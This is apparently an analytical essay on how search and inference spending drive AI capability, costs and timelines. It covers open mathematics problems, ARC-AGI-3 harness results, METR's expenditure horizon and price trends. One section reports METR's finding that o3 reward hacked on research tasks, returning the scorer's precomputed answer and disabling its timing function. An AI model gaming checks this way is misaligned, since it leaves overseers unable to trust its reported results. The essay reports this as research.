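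Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, explains that people had missed the construction because finding it required a mathematician to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's grid to more exotic number systems, and know the relevant number theory well. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the group, had briefly considered a similar approach but gave up because such attempts take a long time and often fail. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, he credits AI systems with being able to go on for longer without getting overwhelmed, which is roughly what search provides.

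### How many hints a search can replace

Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He offers a rough way to measure this. Suppose an expert could reconstruct a proof in time t after receiving a hint that is k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible sequence of k bits, so the difficulty of the proof is about

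2^k + t

"Look for a counterexample" is a hint of one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because it surprised everyone.

The same reasoning applies to a system with a policy. Finding an idea to which the policy gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits of search, so the queen sacrifice, at 1%, takes 6.6 bits. Each tenfold increase in search adds another 3.3 bits. A proof that needs six independent ideas, each with a probability of 1%, takes about 40 bits, or a trillion attempts on average. If the system can tell after each idea whether it was right, it needs only about 100 attempts per idea, or 600 in total. Checking partial progress can therefore help far more than increasing the amount of search.

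Gowers guesses that the unit-distance proof needed a fairly short sequence of hints, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which introduced several surprising tools, would need a much longer one. He calls this wild speculation, but Understanding AI reports a result that fits it: the publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved the unit-distance conjecture after a mathematician gave it a small hint. Gowers nevertheless bets that AI mathematics is not about to reach a plateau.

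Daniel Litt, another member of the group, points to a different limit. The best autonomous results have come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. In his field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people work on long programmes that need new theory. AI has had little effect there so far, though he expects that to change soon.

### Two problems out of 68

Announcements of solved problems leave out most of the failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but they don't show how often it does. To measure that rate, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave several models the same 68 problems, which Bloom chose from the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Epoch AI allowed one attempt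 per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The set was chosen to be hard, so the rate for all open Erdős problems is probably higher. The budget was also small, at most $20,400 for a full run. Epoch AI has since listed solutions to 17 of the 68, found with or without AI, so at least a quarter of the problems were solvable with existing or slightly newer methods. All of these solutions are too recent to have been in the tested models' training data.

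### Ten thousand agents and a proof few can read

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open mathematical problems, and supplied Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original question and judge whether the result mattered. None of the ten had been peer reviewed at that point. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it turned out to have found existing solutions in the literature.

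Some of Astra's advantage may have come from being the first model tried on these problems. A reader quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* says that two other models later proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, although knowing that a solution is within reach is a useful hint.

A much larger search followed in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, and a version in Lean. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly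 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. At $20 per million tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 5.5, the output alone would cost $2.6 million, more than 8,000 times the budget for a problem in FrontierMath Erdős. Unlike independent samples, these agents could build on one another's results.

How much the search found by itself is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on a related problem for almost a year, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he then asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training.

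NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported on 22 September that mathematicians believe the proof is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted the proof at the time of the announcement. The 166-page manuscript is so hard to read that, according to James Maynard of Oxford, it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Mathematicians want proofs partly for the ideas in them, but Lean checks only whether the steps are valid. So even in mathematics, search has done best on the part of the work that a computer can check.

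### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people needed, so it is not the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories into summaries.

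| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised Astra's score by 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Much of the extra thinking in the Standard harness apparently went into redoing work the model had already done and lost.

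An earlier test supports this explanation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens by a factor of six.

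The widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two harnesses, as TNW points out. With the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score. But the higher score is more relevant for judging what a search-augmented system can do, because such a system includes its surrounding software and OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games in ARC Prize's benchmark have fixed rules and fixed goals, so they lack the open-endedness of the real world.

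### When actions persist

In the SELF-POT benchmark, Yang and colleagues included 160 tasks in which an agent operates apps and cannot undo its actions. The agent could draft several plans and choose one to carry out, but it could not try a task three times and keep the best result.

In programming, where the models could run candidate programs on public examples, making two attempts gained 31 correct results across the five cheap models and lost none. On the app tasks, drafting two plans instead of acting directly gained 49 correct results but lost 83, so scores fell by an average of 4.2 points. Drafting more plans did no better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 tasks by acting directly, but only 55 when it reviewed its own progress after every two steps. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 without any of these methods.

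This is weaker evidence against search than the averages suggest. Two of the five models often failed before starting the task because they didn't produce a usable plan or make a valid choice between plans. MiniMax M2.5 failed this way in 159 of 160 attempts in one setting. DeepSeek, the best of the five, completed 82 tasks with two plans, up from 78, a small gain that could be chance. The app tasks also differ from the programming tasks in difficulty and kind of feedback, so persistence may not be the main cause. The decline under self-review is harder to dismiss, and it resembles other long runs in which models reconsidered good answers and made them worse.

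### When the grader is a person or a model

Research papers have no answer key, so Kirgis and colleagues asked people who knew the subject to judge the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), they gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and authors with their own answer to a question may be harder to please than other reviewers. Still, the pattern fits the table of tasks, since the agents managed the engineering, where code either runs or fails, but fell short where someone had to judge whether the work answered the question well.

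Expert judgement is also too slow to guide a search through thousands of drafts. A model can grade them instead, but as with repeated sampling, a larger search is more likely to find drafts that the grader overrates.

Even automatic scoring has such flaws. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a fast piece of code, it found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a function the scorer needed to measure speed. Anyone who read the code could see this trick, but it would be much harder to catch a research plan that impresses its grader for the wrong reasons.

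### Chollet's objection: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, has argued since 2019 that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Developers can also use search to produce skill, so by this definition a system that needs a million attempts to solve a puzzle is not very intelligent, even if it solves every puzzle.

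Astra's results weaken this objection. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. It learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed, and experience is the scarce resource in most real work.

Astra still cost far more than human players. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so the $18,817 for Astra's best run would have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts. If efficiency includes computation, people remain ahead. But this bears more on whether Astra should be called intelligent than on what it can do. The part of Chollet's objection about novelty remains. ARC-AGI-3 tests new games of a familiar kind, so success there doesn't show how a system would handle a task for which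 nobody has defined a goal.

### LeCun's objection: errors add up, and words are not a world

Yann LeCun, for many years the head of AI research at Meta, has long argued that systems which write one token after another cannot reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is about errors. If each step of an answer has an independent chance e of going irreparably wrong, the chance that n steps are all sound is

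(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 5%, an answer of 100 steps succeeds 0.6% of the time.

The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that errors can't be repaired. Reasoning models go back and correct themselves, as R1-Zero learned to do. If a model corrects 95% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.25% and the same answer succeeds 78% of the time. If it corrects only half of them, the answer succeeds 8% of the time. The argument therefore fails where models can reliably catch their mistakes, as in programming, but keeps much of its force where mistakes are hard to tell from correct statements.

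LeCun also argues that planning requires a model of the world that predicts what an action will lead to, and that text alone cannot supply one. He still wants systems to plan by searching over the predictions of a learned world model. Astra did something close to this on ARC-AGI-3. It represented the games as compact logical rules in its notes, and when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it built simulators and search programs for them. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

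So a language model can build a world model and search in it, at least for small worlds that have fixed rules and respond immediately. LeCun can reply that customers, patients and rival companies don't follow fixed rules or respond immediately. A simulated customer who reacts differently from a real one would mislead a search much as KataGo's blind spot did, and a company might need months to discover the error.

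### Would checkable AI research be enough?

Optimists answer most of these objections by arguing that search only has to work on AI research. Better research produces better models, and those may also be better at business strategy. Much of AI research has measurable goals, such as making code run faster, reducing the computation that training requires, or improving how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Prediction is especially important to this argument because as language models predicted text more accurately, they also improved at writing essays and giving advice, although their original training scored neither. A search that improved only prediction could therefore make models more capable in general.

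Some evidence supports the first step. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important operation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Anthropic's teams of agents beat human researchers on a well-specified alignment problem. But the AlphaEvolve result also suggests that a large improvement in one checkable part may do little for the whole.

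The main difficulty is the cost of a check. By the usual rules, training a model with N parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 120 × N² FLOP. Suppose a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, a round figure for illustration.

| Model trained in the experiment | Cost of one experiment | Experiments for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | $1.20 | 830,000 |
| 1 billion | $120 | 8,300 |
| 10 billion | $12,000 | 83 |
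| 100 billion | $1.2 million | fewer than one |

Researchers can afford to search over thousands of ideas with small models, but not with large ones. They would have to test ideas on small models, which is an imperfect check because the gains may not carry over to large models. If one idea in a thousand helps large models, and the small test also passes 1% of the useless ones, finding one good idea would take about 11 confirming experiments. Those experiments cost $130,000 with 10-billion-parameter models and $13 million with 100-billion-parameter models. Work that makes existing code faster avoids most of this problem, because a computer can time the code without training anything.

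METR proposes a measure that takes such costs into account: the largest budget at which an agent scores at least as well as a person given the same budget. The budget should include the cost of running experiments as well as the agent's tokens. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people with small budgets and worse with large ones, though this could change. If METR is right, agents are currently best at the quick early improvements, and the reply holds only if they keep improving at the larger budgets where people now overtake them.

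Some parts of AI research have no score at any price. Somebody must decide which abilities are worth measuring, whether a surprising result deserves a year of work, and whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so elsewhere. If checkable work takes up a share f of research time and automation makes it instantaneous, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

which is 2 if f is a half and 10 if f is nine tenths. Researchers can raise f by favouring questions that suit automation, such as replacing an argument about network design with a thousand small experiments. But the time spent waiting for a large training run belongs to the other share, however easy its result is to check.

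## What capability bought with search costs

Search costs money even where it works and someone can check the answers. The sceptic replies to the fourth premise that each further step costs ten times as much as the last, so the cost soon exceeds what the answers are worth.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, argues that many people misread charts like the one OpenAI published for o1. That chart shows compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used, so a straight line means that equal gains require exponentially more compute. A logarithmic scale is usually on the vertical axis, where a straight line means that something grows by the same factor every year.

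Suppose that each extra 10 points costs ten times more, and that a system scores 40% for $1 per problem.

| Score | Cost per problem | Cost of each point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1 | |
| 50% | $10 | $0.90 |
| 60% | $100 | $9 |
| 70% | $1,000 | $90 |

As in the earlier example with tokens, a gain of 30 points costs 1,000 times the original price, and the last 10 points account for 90% of the total. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same money would buy only 10 more points. A method that gained 20 points per tenfold increase in spending would help more, because 30 points would then cost about 32 times the original price instead of 1,000. Ord's example is alpha-beta search, which halves the exponent in the cost of searching a game. He would be similarly impressed by a method whose curve flattens at 80% where earlier ones flattened at 40%.

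Ord calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force, which means trying the same basic approach over and over. The repeated-sampling curves that Brown and colleagues measured are about as straight as o1's between 20% and 80%, so o1's straight line doesn't show whether it searched more cleverly than repeated sampling does. Ord guesses that it did, because OpenAI took a long time to develop o1.

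### What o3's record cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of ARC puzzles. The preview solved 75.7% of the puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times the compute. Samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The score rose by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

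OpenAI had not put the preview on sale, so ARC Prize had to estimate its price from other models. The estimates per puzzle changed a great deal, although the test itself stayed the same:

| Estimate | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025, at the price of o1-pro | about $200 | up to $30,000 |
| December 2025, at the price of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

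Sherwood News reported the rise to as much as $30,000. Ord (2025) remarked that people had told him the price would quickly come down, but it had gone up tenfold. One row of ARC Prize's table still seems to use the March price. It lists $66,772 for 111 million tokens, which would cost $8,880 at the later rate of $80 per million. The ratio of 172 between the two settings is more reliable than the dollar figures.

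ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. At the latest estimate, the smaller setting costs about five times as much as a person and the larger one about 900 times as much. Customers could not get the preview's performance, because OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which scored 41% at its low setting, according to The Decoder.

Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, at which rate a thousandfold fall would take about five years. The cost has probably fallen faster for these puzzles. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's small o4-mini model scored 21% at about five cents per puzzle, while the older o1-pro needed about $11, or 220 times as much, for a comparable score.

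### Larger tasks or worse value

People's scores also form a straight line when plotted against cost on a logarithmic axis. Suppose a test has four equal groups of tasks, which take an engineer 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. At $120 an hour, a budget of $12 per task is enough for the first group, $120 for the first two, $1,200 for the first three and $12,000 for all four. The engineer's score rises by 25 points with each tenfold increase in spending, only because each group of tasks takes ten times as long as the one before.

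Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, therefore separates two reasons why AI systems use more compute than before. They may be completing larger tasks, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Two invented agents show the difference:

| Task, in human time | Human cost | Agent A | Agent B |
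|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $12 (10% of human cost) | $12 (10%) |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | $120 (10%) | $1,200 (100%) |
| 100 hours | $12,000 | $1,200 (10%) | $120,000 (1,000%) |

Agent A's bill grows a hundredfold but stays at a tenth of the human's, so cost is no reason to stop at 100 hours. Agent B costs as much as a person at 10 hours and ten times as much at 100. Only B's pattern indicates a limit, because an agent that starts at 10% of human cost can increase its relative spending tenfold only once before people become cheaper. After that, any further useful gain has to come from a better model or cheaper computing.

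Greenblatt expects a given model to behave like Agent A on tasks up to some length and like Agent B on longer ones, with better models behaving like Agent A on longer tasks than before. He suspects that this improvement accounts for most progress in 2025. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was probably an exception, because he thinks some of the key advances behind it let models make good use of much more compute relative to human cost. His charts use made-up data, so the shape of the curves is a hypothesis.

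An agent loses its cost advantage over people sooner if its costs rise faster with task length. For tasks with answers that are easy to check, Greenblatt suggests that eight times the compute might double the length of task an agent can do. A person's cost only doubles, so the agent's relative cost quadruples with each doubling in task length. An agent that starts at 10% of a person's cost would therefore cost as much as the person on tasks only about three times longer. AISI's cybersecurity results imply a slower rise, with about 2.9 times the tokens for each doubling. If that trend held, task length could double about six times before the agent cost as much as a person.

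### What agents cost per hour

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for this pattern in a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. He divided the cost of an agent's attempt at a task by the time the task takes a person, to get an hourly rate he could compare with an engineer's $120. He called the point where an agent's rate is lowest its "sweet spot". The rates at these points ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3.

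| Agent | On easier tasks | Near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 per hour | $13 per hour |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

GPT-5's lower rate is for tasks of about 45 minutes, and its higher rate is for two-hour tasks. A 45-minute task therefore cost about $10, or 11% of the human price, while a two-hour task cost $240, the same as the human price. The cost grew about 24-fold while the task length grew less than threefold, which is Greenblatt's second kind of increase.

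These rates are for attempts that succeed half the time. If the user can recognise a failure and try again, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. At o3's limit of 1.5 hours, an attempt cost about $525, so a success would cost about $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for a person.

Ord found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He called this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in spending drives part of METR's trend. But he had only a handful of models, and METR may have overestimated OpenAI's prices severalfold, because it based them on o1's price. His figures near each agent's limit are also the costs for a buyer who keeps paying until the agent stops improving. A sensible buyer would stop near the sweet spot and give longer tasks to a person.

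### The budget at which people become better value

METR proposes a measure for AI research called the "expenditure horizon", which is the largest budget, in dollars, at which an agent still does at least as well as a person. If an agent outperforms people at every budget, there is no horizon to measure.

METR (2026) tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%. METR combined their answers with a language model's estimates for the other improvements and concluded that each further 1% saving takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

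METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments, starting from the record of March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. It had reached about 1.3% after spending $3,300, which is what a person would achieve with the same money. It gained almost nothing more from the rest of its budget, whereas a person would achieve about 4% with $10,000.

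If the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, running it again from its own result would not help much. METR compares this to apple picking. Once an agent has picked all the apples it can reach, a second agent like it finds few left, while a person can still reach the higher ones. A buyer can therefore save money by paying the agent for the easy gains and then hiring people for the harder ones.

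Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs, and METR says its setup was probably wasteful. Yet making the agents cheaper would hardly change the horizon. If Opus had made the same gains for a fifth of the money, it would still have levelled off at about 1.5%. A person needs about $3,750 to reach that level, so the horizon would rise only from $3,300 to about $3,750. A model that could find more kinds of improvement would raise the horizon much further.

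The result is far more sensitive to the estimate of human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The raw speedups also overstate the value of the agents' work. The contest's maintainer would accept about 60% of Opus's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because some changes only exploited the exact target. But the starting record already included improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains. METR did not test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The experiment also did not test people working with agents, which is how most research teams would use them.

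### Old results get cheaper while new ones get dearer

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that every model in his comparison was the best available when it came out. His figures therefore leave out how quickly the same performance becomes cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

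Epoch AI estimates that the cost of performing a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. It attributes the fall to smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, shorter reasoning, more efficient software and better chips. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

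With cost held constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast. Controlling for cost made much less difference on competition mathematics and software issues. These estimates are rough, and for software issues they do not rule out the possibility that the price of a fixed score stayed the same or rose. Among the models that were the best value at some point, a typical run of the whole GPQA test cost about eight cents, so costs could rise a long way before they were comparable to an expert's fee.

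Other estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 13 a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no measurable fall in the last seven months. The first version of Zhu's index, from August 2026, showed a faster decline and included a result for the price per completed task. Zhu has since withdrawn the per-task result because the data cannot show whether that price rose or fell.

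Epoch AI's estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, including any saving from using fewer tokens, while Zhu's tracks only per-token list prices across the whole market. Someone who needs one particular result can switch to the cheapest model that delivers it, so Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to how long that buyer must wait for the price to fall. It may still be too optimistic for real work, because small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

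The wait depends on how far the price has to fall:

| Required fall in price | At 40% a year | At 5 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 13 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 9 years | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 13.5 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 2.7 years |

If each new record also costs more than the last, the wait for it to become affordable grows. Suppose old results become 10 times cheaper each year and new records 10 times more expensive. An ability that first appears in 2026 at 10 times an affordable price becomes affordable in 2027. One that appears in 2027 at 100 times an affordable price becomes affordable in 2029, and one that appears in 2028 at 1,000 times becomes affordable in 2031. Affordable systems then improve half as fast as the record-setting ones. That would support Ord's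 prediction that practical use will lag further and further behind, although the affordable systems in this example keep improving.

A chip shortage could lengthen the wait for the best models. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents with long histories. It expects prices for the most capable models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

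### When one expensive success is enough

A high price delays use most when every new case needs its own search. Reviewing 100,000 contracts at $4,560 each, as in o3's larger setting, would cost a company $456 million. Even at $26 each, it would cost $2.6 million. Such a company will wait for a cheaper model, and because it has so many cases, its supplier will usually do better to put more compute into training.

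A proof, a faster algorithm or a new material has to be found only once. Suppose a better program would shorten a $1 billion training run by 1%, saving $10 million. If a search costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding such a program, the expected cost of a success is $5 million. The search is worth paying for, even though nobody would spend that much to answer a customer's question.

The cost of a solution has to include the cost of the failed attempts. Epoch AI tested Astra on 68 open Erdős problems with a limit of $300 per problem, and Astra solved two, so each solution cost at most $10,200. That would pay a mathematician for about 85 hours at $120 an hour, which is not obviously a bad price for solving an open problem.

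A large laboratory can also train its next model on the results of a search, which spreads the cost over all its customers. Some searches are therefore worthwhile even when no individual customer would pay for them.

All of this depends on recognising the success cheaply. If a search produces 1,000 research plans and an expert needs eight hours to judge each one, the reviews cost $960,000 at $120 an hour. Falling token prices would make the plans cheaper to produce but not to review.

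## What each view implies for AI timelines

Forecasters usually predict when AI systems will reach a given level of ability by extending a trend. If part of that trend came from spending more on each task, they also have to assume something about how long that spending will keep growing. Few of them state this assumption, although it can change the predicted date by years.

### Three ways a time horizon can grow

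A model's time horizon depends on how good the model is and on how many tokens it may use. If the horizon follows a power law in tokens, as AISI's cybersecurity figures suggested, then

horizon = A · (spending per task / price per token)^k

where A stands for what the model can do with a given number of tokens. The horizon can therefore rise because the model is better, because someone spends more, or because tokens are cheaper.

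Suppose, with invented figures, that the best horizon rises from 2 to 8 hours in a year, which is two doublings, and that the new model would reach only 4 hours with last year's number of tokens. One doubling then comes from the model and the other from a larger token budget. If k is 0.65, the second doubling takes 2.9 times as many tokens. If the price per token halved and spending per task grew by 45%, cheaper tokens multiplied the horizon by 1.57 and the extra spending multiplied it by 1.27, which together make 2.

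Someone who knows only that the horizon quadrupled will extrapolate from the first row of this table. The last column shows the time until the horizon reaches 167 hours, about one working month.

| What continues | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | Wait for one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better models, cheaper tokens, more spending | 4 times | 32 hours | 512 hours | 2.2 years |
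| Better models and cheaper tokens | 3.1 times | 25 hours | 247 hours | 2.7 years |
| Better models only | 2 times | 16 hours | 64 hours | 4.4 years |

If spending stops rising, the month-long horizon arrives only half a year later, because the same money keeps buying more tokens as prices fall. If the token budget stops growing, the wait doubles. Zhu estimates that token prices fall 40% a year, close to the halving in this example, though the decline may have stalled.

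Progress rarely splits this cleanly between better models and larger token budgets, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. Suppose an old model has a horizon of 1 hour with a small budget and 2 hours with a large one, while a new model has horizons of 2 and 8 hours. The total gain, from 1 hour to 8, is three doublings. If we change the model first, the model accounts for one doubling and the budget for two. If we raise the budget first, the shares are reversed. Both orders are valid, so anyone who claims that "half of the progress came from spending" needs to state the budget at which they compare the models.

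With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that horizons on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, like the one it found with 50 million tokens, horizons would double every 2.9 months. A low, fixed token limit removes the effect of using more tokens, but it also hides some of the models' improvement.

### Ord's case for longer timelines

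If further scaling of base models and reinforcement learning brings as little as Ord thinks, developers will have to rely on longer runs, whose cost recurs with every task. He concluded in October 2025 that this lengthens timelines, and in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum he expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

He also expects the first human-level systems to have less immediate effect. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if each copy needs 100 times as much compute to reach the same ability, a cluster that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them before they changed the economy. On this view,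 an ability can exist for years before it matters to most people.

The main reply to Ord is that better algorithms and cheaper chips keep adding *effective compute*, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computation. The reader who expected a tenfold gain every 1.6 years multiplied a threefold yearly gain from algorithms by a 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware to get 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, even with logarithmic returns, capability would rise by the same amount every 1.6 years without any growth in spending.

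This is a good reply to the claim that progress will stop, but a weaker one to the claim that it will slow. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. With the same threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or tenfold every 10 months. By the critics' own figures, progress would therefore be about half as fast once spending levelled off. The disagreement is then mostly about when spending will level off and whether something else will make up for the lost growth.

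Progress in algorithms may also depend on growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a network design that saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruples the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, some of the gains people credit to algorithms would stop too. Davidson agrees that this counts against very rapid progress from software alone, but he thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress over a few months, and training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He asks the companies to publish the data.

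Some forecasters with much shorter timelines than Ord's have also expected compute to grow more slowly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, their scenario in which AI systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. They expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to hold progress back further, not counting AI's help with the research, and their short timelines depended on that help.

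### Tillman's case for a faster frontier

Tillman believes that test-time scaling has probably already sped up general progress, mainly through models that learned to reason at length. He thinks compute extrapolation, the ability to benefit from runs far longer than those in training, could have an even larger effect. It would especially speed up the most impressive capabilities, because someone will pay for an extremely long run to get them.

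Whether search brings dates forward once or speeds up progress depends on whether its lead over systems without search grows. At the critics' figure of one tenfold step in effective compute every 1.6 years, a constant lead of one step would bring every ability forward by 1.6 years without changing the pace of progress afterwards. If the lead grew by half a step each year, capability would advance by 1.125 steps a year instead of 0.625, which is 80% faster, until the lead stopped growing.

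Tillman expects developers to extend the lead by helping models manage long histories and by having many agents work together. AISI's tests support him on some benchmarks but not others.

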